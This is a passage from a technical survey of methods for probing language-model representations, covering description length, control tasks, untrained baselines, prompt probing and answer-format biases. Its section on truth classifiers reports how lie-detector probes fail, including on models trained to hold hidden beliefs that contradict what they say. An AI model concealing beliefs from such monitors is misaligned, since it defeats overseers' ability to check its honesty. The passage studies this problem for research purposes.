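| 1–2 | nothing | 0.50 | 2.00 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 2 labels | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 4 labels | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.60 | 2.95 |
| 9–16 | 8 labels | 0.95 | 0.59 | 0.95 | 0.59 |
| Total | | | 3.84 | | 7.54 |

Without a probe, the labels would take 16 bits to encode. Both probes end up equally good, but encoding the labels takes almost twice as many bits with model B because its probe needed more examples to reach that level.

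The total has two parts. If the receiver had started with the final probe, all 16 labels would have taken about 1.2 bits with either model. The remaining 2.7 bits for A and 6.4 for B come from having to learn the probe. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) calls this part the excess loss. On a graph of the loss on each new example, it is the area between the curve and its final level.

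The **variational code** charges for the probe directly. Before training, both sides agree on a distribution α over the probe's weights. Training then produces a narrower distribution β, and the code length is:

L = KL(β ‖ α) − the average over β of Σ log₂ p(label)

The first term, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the number of bits it takes to narrow α down to β. For instance, if α makes every value between −4 and 4 equally likely, it takes 3 bits to place a weight within an interval of length 1, and 7 bits for an interval of length 1/16. A weight that can stay anywhere in the original range needs no bits. Training minimises the sum, so the probe becomes more complicated only if this saves more bits on the labels than it adds to the first term.

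### Real labels, random labels and random networks

Voita and Titov tested both codes on the recurrent model ELMo with 45 part-of-speech tags. For comparison, they used a control task that gives each word in the vocabulary one random tag, used wherever the word appears. Code lengths are in thousands of bits.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real / random tags | Online code, real / random | Variational code, real / random |
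|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 93.7% / 96.3% | 173 / 302 | 163 / 267 |
| First contextual layer | 97.5% / 91.9% | 96 / 515 | 85 / 470 |
| Second contextual layer | 97.3% / 89.4% | 115 / 717 | 103 / 612 |

At the embedding layer, the probe is more accurate on random tags than on real ones, because the word alone determines its random tag, while the real tag of a word like "love" depends on the sentence. But the probe has to learn the random tags word by word, which makes the code longer. The variational code also removes neurons that add more to the code length than they save. The probe started with two hidden layers of 1,000 neurons each. At the first contextual layer, the code kept 55 and 35 of them for real tags, and 272 and 260 for random tags.

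Code length was also more stable than accuracy. Accuracy did not favour the real tags in eight of the ten probe designs applied to the embeddings, but the code for real tags was shorter in all ten. Changing the random seed could reverse the ranking of ELMo's two contextual layers by accuracy, but not by code length. *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations* (2025) measures code length because ordinary probe results depend heavily on training settings.

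However, some of the difference in code length between real parts of speech and random tags comes from the tasks themselves. Real parts of speech follow patterns, while tags assigned at random are hard to learn from any representation, so some of the difference would appear even with a poor model.

Voita and Titov's other experiment avoids this problem by keeping the task fixed and changing the network. They replaced all of ELMo's weights above the embeddings with random ones. For labelling phrases, such as noun phrases, the online code was 1,149 thousand bits with embeddings alone, 1,081 with the random network and 570 with the trained one. Random layers provided only 12% of the saving over embeddings alone, and training provided the rest. For grammatical relations between words, the figures were 175, 106 and 74, so random layers provided 68% of the saving. Some of ELMo's advantage therefore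 comes from the network's structure, as Tenney and colleagues had also found.

### How WS and the online code differ

Talmor and colleagues described WS as related to the online code, since both reward early success, but the two weight the learning curve very differently. With the training sizes from *oLMpics*, the online code would use a probe trained on 62 examples to encode only the next 63 of 4,000 labels (1.6%), and a probe trained on 2,000 to encode the remaining half. WS instead gives the smallest training set the most weight.

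The two measures can rank models differently. Suppose model A reaches 90% accuracy after 62 examples and never improves, while model B stays at 60% until it has seen 500 examples and then reaches 99%. A's WS is 90 and B's is about 76. But if the task has two possible answers and each probe's confidence matches its accuracy, the online code is about 1,910 bits for A and 770 for B, because B's higher accuracy means it needs fewer bits for thousands of later labels.

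A's quick start seems more relevant to the question of what pre-training supplied, and WS captures it better. But WS ignores how confident the answers are, and its weights are arbitrary. The code length has a precise meaning, but it depends on dataset size. Reporting the whole curve, or the two parts of the code length separately, avoids choosing between the two measures.

### Prior knowledge or convenient features?

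Even a steep learning curve doesn't show that the model already knew the task, because its hidden states may happen to group the examples in a way that suits the labels. Mehri and Schütze (2026), in *Knowledge That Is Linear Before Fine-Tuning Generalizes After It*, tested this with facts the models couldn't have known. They took a known relation, such as the continent of a place, and replaced each answer with an arbitrary animal name. If Europe becomes "crab", for example, Paris and Munich both get the label "crab". They fine-tuned models to complete sentences that were about emblems in an invented novel and didn't mention continents, then tested them on places left out of the training.

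Before fine-tuning, the researchers measured how well a linear probe could predict the original answers from the hidden states, and how well the model itself could state them. They did this for 70 relations in 11 models with 2 to 27 billion parameters. Within each model, the probe's accuracy strongly predicted how well the new relation carried over to unseen cases (correlations of 0.87 to 0.92). The model's own recall predicted this less well (0.63 to 0.74). The probe remained the better predictor after the researchers controlled for recall, the number of answers, the number of training subjects and how often the subjects appear in pre-training text.

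The mistakes followed a similar pattern. If a fine-tuned model answered "Munich" with the animal that stood for Asia, the researchers translated the animal back into "Asia" and checked whether the model would have suggested that before fine-tuning. The wrong answer was among the probe's top three for 21.5% of the errors, compared with 8.8% when the researchers shuffled the errors among subjects. It was among the model's own top three for 11.5% of the errors, compared with 7.3% after shuffling.

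Mehri and Schütze trained every model until it had learned all its examples, so they measured how far the learning carried over, not how quickly it happened. They also didn't alter the hidden states to test their effect on the outcome. Still, their results weaken inferences from good or poor generalisation to what a model already knows. A model can generalise from examples of a task it has never encountered because pre-training has already grouped European cities together. That grouping is real knowledge of continents, but not of emblems. And a model that generalises poorly may still be able to state the underlying facts correctly.

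One precaution is to test on answers that never appear in training. *Identifying and Mitigating the Influence of the Prior Distribution* (2025) did this when fine-tuning models on tasks such as counting letters. If "43" is absent from the training answers and the model still gives it correctly for a sequence of 43 letters, the model can't have learned a link between that number and some pattern in the questions. Probes that scored highly on a random split of the data fell to almost 0% on this kind of split. However, an ordinary classifier has to learn separate weights for each label, so it would fail on an unseen label even if the hidden states held the answer. The pre-trained output layer already has weights for "43", so the precaution suits it much better.

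Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, raise a more general objection. They argue that accuracy, learning curves, the number of examples needed and description length all fail to separate cleanly the eliciting of an existing ability from the teaching of a new one. They propose a different quantity:

EDL = bits needed to send the n training labels online − n × the final model's loss per new example

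Excess description length (EDL) estimates how much information from the training labels helps to predict new ones. If 1,000 labels are set by coin tosses, sending them takes about 1,000 bits. Sending 1,000 more using the final model's predictions would take about the same number, so the EDL, which is the difference, is about zero. Voita and Titov's random tags differ because each word keeps its tag, so the probe can reuse what it has learned.

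Learning the answer format also complicates the measurement. A model's loss may fall sharply over the first examples as it learns to reply with a single letter, without any change in ability. Donoway and colleagues treat this as a brief effect distinct from learning the task, but it occurs in the part of the curve that WS weights most heavily.

Other recent studies limit how much information training can add. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reports that training 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters can recover up to half of the performance gap that fine-tuning closes. *Bits That Count*, which uses EDL, reports that a few bits from a single example can elicit much of a model's maximum performance when the model already has the ability. So little information could hardly specify a complex skill, but it could select an existing one, since ten bits are enough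 to choose among 1,024 behaviours.

The starting model also matters. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) estimates the length of the shortest program that adapts a model to a task such as mathematical reasoning or translation. A few kilobytes can be enough for strong performance. For the highest performance, models that had only been pre-trained often needed programs of megabytes or gigabytes. Post-training, the later stage that produces chat models, cut this to less than a kilobyte. If a chat model needs very little training to learn a task, post-training may be part of the reason.

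### Training without the right answers

All these methods still give the model some correct answers, which Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) removed in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes its own solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. They rewarded correct solutions in one condition and assigned rewards at random in the other. Random rewards carry no information about which solutions are right, so any improvement has to come from the starting model, the questions and the training process.

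They applied this to saved versions of OLMo-2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using made-up arithmetic problems. Two versions that both started at 3.5% accuracy reached 8.5% and 55% in their best runs with correct rewards, so versions with equal scores before training can differ greatly in how much they improve. An early version gained less than one point on average with either correct or random rewards. By the end of the main pre-training stage, correct rewards added 79.5 points and random ones 4.3. Soon after the model began a further stage on more carefully selected text, random rewards added 26.8 points.

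This last figure is an average over eight runs, four of which ended between 59% and 77.5%. Across 12 versions from that stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the gain of 26.8, and it exceeded 10 points for only three. A single version's result is therefore an unreliable measure of the knowledge stored in that version.

Mao and colleagues also replaced the arithmetic problems used in training with strings of random tokens. When they kept the instruction to solve a maths problem and show the reasoning, one version's score on real problems still rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5%. Without the instruction, its score stayed between 14.5% and 23%. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions and random rewards, so it must already have had the ability. Training may have made only a superficial change, and Mao and colleagues suggest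 that the model may have learned to produce its correct answers more reliably.

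## Does the trained part read the representation or learn the task?

Mao and colleagues could use random rewards, but a classifier probe needs the right answers as labels. When the probe does well on new examples, it may have read the property from the hidden states, or it may have learned the task from the labels and used the hidden states only to identify the word.

On the newspaper text that many part-of-speech tagging studies use, always choosing a word's most common tag gets about 90% of the words right. A probe with 97% accuracy could therefore have learned most of the task itself, by memorising which tag goes with each word.

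### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the control task that Voita and Titov later used to measure how much a probe can memorise. The task assigns each word one of 45 tags at random, with common tags more likely, and the word keeps that tag in every sentence.

Pre-training can't have taught the model these random tags, so a hidden state helps predict them only by identifying the word. The best possible score is roughly the share of test words that also occurred in the training data. Selectivity is accuracy on the real tags minus accuracy on the random ones.

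Hewitt and Liang trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using ELMo's first contextual layer. The results are in percent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Linear, compressing the hidden state to 10 numbers | 97.0 | 64.0 | 33.0 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 1,000 neurons | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| MLP with one hidden layer of 10 neurons | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

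The large MLP beats the linear probe by 0.1 points on real tags and by 21.6 points on random ones. Its tiny advantage on real tags could easily come from its greater capacity to memorise. Cutting its hidden layer from 1,000 neurons to 10 barely reduced its accuracy on real tags, so most of the capacity was unnecessary. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of a network during training, was the most popular way to restrain probes, but it slightly lowered the large MLP's selectivity, to 4.1.

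The large MLP also often labelled "Systems" as a plural proper noun in company names such as "Environmental Systems Co.", although the correct tag was singular. The linear probe made this mistake much less often. Hewitt and Liang suspect that the MLP found separate signs that the word was plural and that it was a proper noun, and combined them itself. If so, the distinction came from the probe rather than from ELMo. However, the MLP was better than the linear probe at telling adjectives from nouns in phrases like "rental equipment".

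A second task was to predict which other word in the sentence each word depends on grammatically. The control version randomly assigned each vocabulary word one of three rules: always attach to itself, to the first word or to the last word. A bilinear probe, which scores pairs of words using weighted products of the numbers in their hidden states, got 89.0% on the real task and 82.4% on the control, a selectivity of 6.6. (The paper's text gives 16.7, but its table lists that figure for a version with dropout.) An MLP with one hidden layer got 92.3% on the real task and 93.0% on the control, a selectivity of −0.7.

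Selectivity can be negative because memorising one of three rules per word is easier than working out which words depend on which, so a negative value doesn't mean that ELMo lacks grammar. Selectivity depends on the difficulty of both tasks as well as on the probe, so a selectivity of 6.6 on one task can't be compared with 26.0 on another.

A high control score shows only that a probe could have memorised the real task, not that it did. Pimentel and colleagues want the best available estimate of mutual information, so they see no reason to prefer a selective probe if a less selective one predicts new examples better.

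### When accuracy and selectivity rank layers differently

Several studies had found that part-of-speech probes do slightly better on ELMo's first contextual layer than on its second. Hewitt and Liang found the same with their linear probe, but selectivity reversed the order:

| Input to the linear probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network on top of ELMo's word vectors | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |
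| ELMo, first contextual layer | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, second contextual layer | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |

The first layer is 0.6 points ahead on accuracy, and the second is 5.4 points ahead on selectivity. Hewitt and Liang suggest that because the first layer is closer to the word vectors, a probe can identify the word more easily there and use it to guess the tag. The first layer's accuracy lead may then have little to do with how well it represents parts of speech.

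The second layer's selectivity is higher only because its score on random tags is lower. Making words harder to identify lowers that score without adding grammatical information, so the higher selectivity doesn't make the second layer better at representing real tags. The description lengths that Voita and Titov measured for real tags are shorter for the first layer, and conditional probing favours it too. The ranking by selectivity also depends on the task and the probe. For grammatical dependencies, the bilinear probe has higher accuracy and slightly higher selectivity on the first layer.

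The comparison with the untrained network is more convincing. The probe on ELMo's second layer is only 0.3 points more accurate than the probe on random weights, but it has much poorer access to the identity of the word. It must compensate with something that ELMo learned in training, so the small gain in accuracy understates the value of that training.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Another control is the untrained network, which Tenney and colleagues and Voita and Titov compared with ELMo. Zhang and Bowman (2018) had already made this comparison for other recurrent networks, using an MLP probe, in *Language Modeling Teaches You More Syntax than Translation Does*. They used the same 45 tags and a harder set of 1,327 "supertags", which describe how a word combines with its neighbours. They also varied the number of labelled sentences given to the probe.

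The following accuracies are for the first contextual layer. The trained network is a bidirectional language model that learned from 63 million sentences.

| Labelled data for the probe | Task | Word's most common tag | Untrained network | Trained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (about 40,000 sentences) | Part of speech | 89.9 | 93.7 | 96.7 |
| 10% | Part of speech | 88.6 | 90.5 | 96.0 |
| 1% | Part of speech | 81.8 | 74.5 | 94.8 |
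| All | Supertags | 71.6 | 85.4 | 93.0 |
| 10% | Supertags | 68.3 | 77.0 | 90.1 |
| 1% | Supertags | 62.3 | 60.9 | 83.9 |

When the probe is trained on all the data, pre-training the network improves part-of-speech tagging by only 3 points. With 1% of the data, the improvement is 20 points, and the probe on the untrained network does worse than simply giving each word its most common tag. Someone who ran only the full-data experiment would conclude that pre-training hardly matters.

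Zhang and Bowman suspected that an untrained network mixes neighbouring words into each hidden state but leaves them identifiable, so a probe given enough labels could memorise combinations of words and their tags. To test this, they trained probes to identify a word a few positions away, choosing from about 1,000 words. Probes did better on the untrained networks than on any trained one. The trained networks gave better results on tags even though they made nearby words harder to identify, so their advantage can't come from the probe memorising those words.

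Pre-training doesn't always beat random weights. Zhang and Bowman also trained autoencoders, networks that learn to reproduce their input. With all the labelled data, none matched the untrained network on parts of speech. With 1% of the data, most outperformed it at their first layer. Which network seems to represent grammar better can thus depend on the amount of labelled data. This is also why researchers plot learning curves and measure description length.

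### Prompts in place of classifiers

Because a classifier can learn the task, one response is to remove it. Li, Cotterell and Sachan (2022) tried this with the smallest GPT-2 in *Probing via Prompting*. They gave the frozen model a sentence followed by the word to be tagged and read the answer from its output layer. They added each tag to the vocabulary with random weights that stayed fixed, and trained only a prefix of 200 vectors placed before the text. For a correct answer, the prefix had to make the model's last hidden state score highest on the right tag's random weights.

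Li and colleagues combined both earlier controls, testing real and random tags on trained GPT-2 and on a copy with random weights:

| Readout | Real tags, trained GPT-2 | Real tags, untrained GPT-2 | Random tags, trained GPT-2 | Random tags, untrained GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned prompt | 94.3 | 13.1 | 74.5 | 7.7 |
| MLP probe | 94.0 | 47.9 | 69.6 | 45.7 |
| Linear probe | 89.6 | 38.8 | 48.8 | 35.8 |
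| Most common tag overall | 12.6 | 12.6 | 6.6 | 6.6 |

On real tags, the learned prompt looks ideal because it does slightly better than the MLP on the trained model but barely beats always guessing the most common tag on the untrained one. Results were similar on four other tasks. For labelling names as people, organisations and so on, the prompt scored 93.8% on the trained model, against 88.4% for the MLP, and on the untrained model it did no better than always guessing the most common label.

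The random tags give the opposite ranking. The prompt's selectivity on trained GPT-2 is 19.8, compared with 24.4 for the MLP and 40.8 for the linear probe. Li and colleagues explain the contradiction by questioning control tasks' assumption that the score on random tags comes from the probe alone. The MLP's score on these tags falls from 69.6% to 45.7% when only GPT-2's weights change, from trained to untrained. Training evidently makes words easier to tell apart, which helps every readout memorise the random tags.

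This is a good objection to treating selectivity as a property of the probe, but it doesn't show that the prompt learns little by itself. The pretrained network couldn't have contained the random tags, and the prompt still learned enough of them to get 74.5%. The prompt can therefore learn a new task when it is used with a trained network. It may have failed on the untrained network only because 200 vectors can't control layers of random weights. Li and colleagues suggest something similar, that the vectors change the hidden states as the network computes them, which is useful only if the network's computation is already orderly. They also point out that their method has trained parameters. The prompt contains at least 153,600, while a linear classifier for the 48 tags in their data needs about 37,000.

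An MLP also gets very different part-of-speech scores from the untrained networks in these two studies, 93.7% from Zhang and Bowman's and 47.9% from Li and colleagues'. The studies used different network designs, texts and tags, and Li and colleagues trained their probes for only one pass through the data. A random-weight score is therefore meaningful only when compared with a trained-model score from the same study.

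### Prompts that learn the answers

Probing for facts might seem to avoid this problem, because learning that Dante was born in Florence shouldn't help anyone guess where John Donne was born. Researchers therefore tuned prompts on one set of facts, tested them on another and treated the higher scores as better lower bounds on what BERT knows.

*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) showed that this was unsafe. It used the 41 Wikidata relations in Petroni and colleagues' LAMA test and a separate training set of about 1,000 facts per relation. A rule that always gave a relation's most common training answer got 17.3% of the test facts right without any language model, because one answer dominates some relations. Antarctica, for example, is the right continent in 72% of cases. A simple classifier that also used the words in the subject's name got 24.6%. It learned that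 anything with "football" in its name is probably a member of FIFA, and that Chevrolet makes the Chevrolet Impala.

Next they checked whether prompts exploit such patterns. Their own method learned five or ten vectors, or started from the vectors of a handwritten prompt, and it found some correct answers even in a BERT with random weights. An earlier method, AutoPrompt, searches for a sequence of ordinary tokens. It got 0% on the random network, but a method that learns nothing from a random network can still learn answers from its training data when it uses a trained one. On the trained BERT, AutoPrompt found prompts for six relations that produced the most common training answer more than 95% of the time. For the relation "position held", its prompt contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", and BERT answered "bishop" for every test item.

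To estimate how much of the improvement was of this kind, Zhong and colleagues divided the test facts. They called a fact easy if the simple classifier, or a BERT with random weights or random word vectors that they had fine-tuned on the training facts, could predict it. The rest were hard. These are the smaller BERT's accuracies in percent, averaged over relations:

| Prompt | All facts | Easy (10,546) | Hard (23,493) |
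|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 31.1 | 41.5 | 24.3 |
| Mined from text and paraphrased | 34.1 | 47.0 | 25.6 |
| AutoPrompt | 42.2 | 68.2 | 26.7 |
| Learned vectors | 48.6 | 75.6 | 33.0 |

Compared with the handwritten prompts, AutoPrompt gained 26.7 points on easy facts and 2.4 on hard ones, while the learned vectors gained 34.1 on easy facts and 8.7 on hard ones. Zhong and colleagues conclude that their method is better both at learning from the training data and at bringing out what BERT already holds. The gain on hard facts supports the second claim, though they warn that facts their three models failed to predict from the training data may still be predictable from it. A fact can also be both easy to guess and stored in BERT, so the gains on easy facts aren't all spurious.

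Tuning could also make answers worse. BERT's answer for Snowdon's continent was "Europe" with the mined prompt but "Antarctica" with the learned vectors.

A tuned prompt therefore doesn't give a lower bound in the sense Petroni and colleagues intended. The bound is reliable only if nobody used labelled facts to choose the prompt, or if the researcher first subtracts what could be learned from those facts alone.

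### Controls that mislead

Random-label controls are now familiar, but researchers don't always run them. Feng, Ma and colleagues (2025) added them to *Learning to Look at the Other Side*, a study of how Llama models represent word meaning, after a reviewer asked. They also tested the models on each word without its sentence, to find out whether the tasks needed context.

Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) use selectivity as their main measure in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*. They tracked 12 properties through the pre-training of two models from Pythia, an open family with saved versions from every stage. Two of the properties were a word's distance from the word it depends on and the number of dependency links between the word and the root of the sentence. Selectivity was negative for both properties at all 19 stages in both models.

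Their explanation is that predicting the random labels only requires identifying the word, which a linear probe can easily do from the hidden state, while distance and depth depend on the rest of the sentence. Selectivity on these tasks still rose steadily during training. The control scores hardly changed, so the rise came almost entirely from better scores on the real task. Selectivity can therefore be negative even when the model is clearly improving, so reporting both scores is more informative than reporting only their difference.

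The opposite distortion appeared when Wang and colleagues predicted how common a word or sequence of words is. They measured the fit with R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always predicting the average and negative for anything worse. No sequence was in both the training and test data, so memorising the random values didn't help in testing, and the control scores were negative. Subtracting these negative scores made selectivity higher than the real score, and sometimes higher than 1. A random-label control measures memorisation only if the same words appear in both the training and test data.

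Another task had a more concrete baseline. A probe had to predict from the start of a sentence whether the next verb would be singular or plural. Always choosing the more common answer gave 66.9% accuracy, and a rule based only on the last word before the verb gave 84.7%. The probe reached about 93%, which is about 26 points above the first baseline, but only the 8 points above the second need explaining.

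Random-label controls can't detect every shortcut, because randomizing the labels destroys whatever pattern the real labels follow. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model saw certain test questions in pre-training, and trains a probe to separate them from questions it can't have seen. If the two sets differ in topic or date, the probe can use that difference, and a random-label control won't reveal it. Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, therefore builds a control from the differences between the sets, using a classifier that receives the model's input embeddings, short character sequences, features such as length and punctuation, and another model's probabilities for the text.

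Braun adds random labels, random directions in the hidden states, and a test that splits the unseen questions in half at random. If a probe finds a difference between the two halves, the method is faulty. But no control can make up for badly chosen question sets. The main requirement is that a person reading only the questions couldn't guess better than chance which set each came from.

Subtracting the control classifier's accuracy from the probe's and attributing the difference to memorisation can produce a false finding if the control is weak. Braun tested this method on simulated hidden states in which nothing was memorised. It raised a false alarm in 3% of runs when the control had 96 features and in 98.8% when it had 1,200. The larger control had more weights to fit from the same few hundred examples, so its accuracy was only 57%, compared with 65% for the smaller one, and the resulting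 gap looked like memorisation.

Comparing how accuracy changes from layer to layer avoids this, since a constant subtracted from every layer cancels out. But surface differences can also become easier or harder to read with depth, so Braun estimates that pattern from the unseen questions and corrects for it. On real Pythia models, the correction varied more than the chance variation it was tested against. One result had a p-value of 0.0075, which would normally count as strong evidence, but it rose to 0.0745 once the calculation allowed for the correction's variation. Selectivity should also be reported with its spread over several random assignments of labels.

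### Truth classifiers on new kinds of lie

Sometimes the unwanted pattern is hard to describe in advance. A probe trained to separate true statements from false ones might detect truth or something else that happened to accompany truth in the training data. Researchers usually check this with a transfer test, training the probe on one dataset and testing it on another where the accompanying patterns differ.

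Researchers use transfer tests on lie detectors, which predict from a model's hidden states whether its answer is honest. Levinstein and Herrmann titled their 2023 paper *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, and results from 2026 suggest that the title still applies. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) asked three models to play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist, and collected 8,916 answers that people then reviewed. Many of the eight existing probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, and the failures were worst when the correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. When the characters differ, a probe can score well just by recognising the character.

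*Did you lie?* (Cooney, 2026) tested four methods of detecting lies: two probes, a classifier based on output probabilities, and a separate model that reads the written reasoning. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four methods were better at detecting prompted lies in more capable models. Both probes and the probability-based classifier did much worse on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. The method that reads the reasoning still had a balanced accuracy of 0.82, partly because Cooney had used written reasoning to verify that the models held these beliefs.

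A probe may fail to transfer for several reasons. It may have learned a pattern peculiar to its training data. Or it may have read a property that the model does represent, such as what the character would believe, which the researcher mislabeled as truth. The model might also represent honesty differently in each setting, so that no single direction in the hidden states works for all of them.

Testing a probe on kinds of lie it wasn't trained on can help narrow down what it has learned. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) trains probes on lies that models told when instructed to, counting a wrong answer as a lie only if the model otherwise gets that statement right. It then scores each probe on up to three other kinds of lie. If a probe fails on just one of them, the researcher can look for what sets that kind apart.

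### What would settle the question for one study

A probe may learn the task from its labels, so a study has to measure how much the probe could have learned this way or keep it from helping at test time. For a property of individual words, the simplest step is to put different words in the training and test data, as Acharya and colleagues did for spelling, so that memorising the training words doesn't help. Accuracy on the unseen words is stronger evidence that the probe reads the representation than selectivity is, because selectivity measures what a probe could memorise, not whether it relied on memory.

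For a property that depends on context, the study also needs a good classifier trained on the text alone with the same labels. The last-word rule for verbs is one example, and classifiers that see only the answer options serve the same purpose for multiple-choice questions. The researcher should tune this classifier as carefully as the probe, since a poor one makes the hidden states look better than they are. Training the same probe on an untrained copy of the network, with small and large sets of labels, shows how well the probe can perform using only the network's design and the labels.

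If the probe beats both comparisons with few labels, and still does on a dataset where the likely shortcuts no longer work, pre-training must have made the property easier to extract. If the text-only classifier catches up with more labels, pre-training has mainly reduced the number of labeled examples needed, and the final accuracy is no evidence that the model represented the property. If the text-only classifier does as well from the start, even a probe score of 97% is no evidence of what pre-training added.

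## How the answer format raises or lowers a score

Answer scoring doesn't use a trained classifier, which could learn the task from labels. But the researcher still decides which words count as answers, whether the model sees the options, and whether it must produce a phrase or a letter. Each of these choices can change the score by more than 20 points for the same model. A score may therefore be low only because the format kept the model from using information it has, or high only because the format revealed the answer.

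### Synonyms and common phrases

A correct option can score too low when a language model gives much of its probability to a similar answer that isn't among the options. One question in CommonsenseQA asks what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may give most of its probability to the unlisted "bathtub", which can leave "whirlpool bath" with a lower score than "puddle". Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021) named their paper, *Surface Form Competition*, after this effect. They also report that GPT-3 correctly ranks "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous nation in North America, but chooses "Canada" if the right option is written "U.S. of A."

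Their correction measures how much the question raises an answer's probability. They call it domain-conditional pointwise mutual information (PMI):

PMI(x, y) = log P(y | x) − log P(y | x_domain)

Here x is the question, y is a candidate answer, and x_domain is a short neutral text from the same kind of task, usually just the end of the prompt.

Take the prompt "The bar closed because", with the options "it was crowded" and "it was 3 AM". GPT-3 gives the first option the higher probability, although bars usually close at a fixed hour. The neutral text is "because". In the table, only the −16 comes from GPT-3, and the other log-probabilities are invented:

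| Answer | After "The bar closed because" | After "because" | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| it was crowded | −14 | −15 | 1 |
| it was 3 AM | −16 | −21 | 5 |

"It was crowded" is likely after any "because", and PMI removes that advantage, which reverses the ranking. The wording of the time also changes the score. GPT-3 scored "it was 3:30 AM" at about −20, four points lower than "it was 3 AM", although the two mean nearly the same thing.

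The table gives the zero-shot accuracy, in percent, of the largest GPT-3 model. The third column shows how often the model chose the right answer when given only the neutral text, without the question.

| Test | Chance | Neutral text only | Probability | Average per token | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 25 | 10.6 | 33.2 | 43.8 | 58.0 |
| CommonsenseQA | 20 | 16.3 | 61.0 | 57.4 | 66.7 |
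| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 25 | 22.6 | 40.2 | 43.2 | 45.5 |
| ARC-Easy | 25 | 36.2 | 73.5 | 67.0 | 63.3 |
| HellaSwag | 25 | 43.5 | 57.6 | 77.2 | 53.5 |

On OpenBookQA, the wrong options tend to be more common phrases, so a model that ignored the question would do much worse than chance. PMI raises accuracy there by almost 25 points. On ARC-Easy and HellaSwag, the right option is often the more probable phrase even without the question, and PMI removes this advantage. Holtzman and colleagues found that many right answers in ARC-Easy are stock phrases, and that HellaSwag has wrong endings that are odd even out of context. So a drop in accuracy under PMI can mean that the ordinary score was too high.

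It is less clear that synonyms cause most of the trouble. To remove competition between them, the researchers reversed the items in COPA, the test of cause and effect, so that the model scored the same words ("the bar closed") after each candidate. If synonyms had been lowering GPT-3's accuracy, its accuracy with ordinary probability scoring should have risen. Across four sizes of GPT-3, it changed by between −1.6 and +1.0 points, while using PMI on the original items raised accuracy by 1.2 to 6 points. The reversed sentences are a little less natural, which may have hidden some improvement.

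Wiegreffe, Finlayson and colleagues (2023), in *Increasing Probability Mass on Answer Choices Does Not Always Improve Accuracy*, worked out when synonyms can't matter. Whatever probability the listed options leave over is the most that their synonyms could have. If it is smaller than the winner's lead, it can't change the result:

1 − (total probability of the options) < P(first) − P(second)

If "whirlpool bath" has a probability of 0.55 and "puddle" has 0.35, then even if the remaining 0.10 all belonged to synonyms of "puddle", that answer would reach only 0.45.

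Listing the options in the prompt moves most of the probability onto them. When the prompt also included two worked examples, competition could have affected at most 5% of the answers from instruction-tuned models on three tests. But accuracy didn't always rise with the probability on the options. OPT 30B and a smaller GPT-3, both without instruction training, did best when the prompt left out the options. PMI always raised accuracy when the options were left out, but it generally lowered accuracy for the two strongest models, which did best when the options were listed.

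### Words the model favours

Many tests use the same few answer words throughout, such as "Positive" and "Negative" for film reviews, and the model may favour one of them regardless of the review. In *Calibrate Before Use*, Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021) traced this bias in GPT-3 to a preference for answers that were frequent in the prompt's worked examples, answers near the end of the prompt, and words common in pre-training text. After three positive examples and then a negative one, a version with 2.7 billion parameters answered "Negative" nearly 90% of the time. Reordering four examples could raise its accuracy from 54.3% to 93.4%. On a test with 14 equally frequent topics, GPT-3 chose "book" 11 times as often as "artist".

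Their correction, contextual calibration, measures the lean by replacing the review with an input that has no content, such as "N/A". With one pair of worked examples, GPT-3 gave "N/A" a 61.8% probability of being positive. The researcher then divides each answer's probability by its probability for the empty input and picks the largest result:

score(i) = p(i | review) / p(i | "N/A")

Suppose a real review gets 0.58 for "Positive" and 0.42 for "Negative". Dividing each by its probability on an empty input gives 0.58/0.618 = 0.94 and 0.42/0.382 = 1.10, so the answer changes to "Negative". In practice, Zhao and colleagues averaged over three empty inputs. The method needs no labelled data beyond the prompt's own examples, and it raised average accuracy by up to 30 points.

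Contextual calibration and PMI both divide an answer's probability by the probability the model gives it without the question. Calibration keeps the worked examples in the prompt when measuring this baseline, so it also corrects for the bias they introduce. However, it replaces the question with "N/A" and assumes that this is neutral. A model might score a missing review as slightly negative, and the correction would then be too large.

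### Letters and positions

Most current multiple-choice tests list the options and compare the probabilities of the letters A to D. The candidates are then all one token long, and rare phrases are at no disadvantage. The model may favour a letter instead. Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Are Not Robust Multiple Choice Selectors*, tested this on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, by moving every right answer to the same letter. These are three of their models' accuracies in percent:

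| Model | Original order | All A | All B | All C | All D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 30B | 53.1 | 68.2 | 54.1 | 50.1 | 41.2 |
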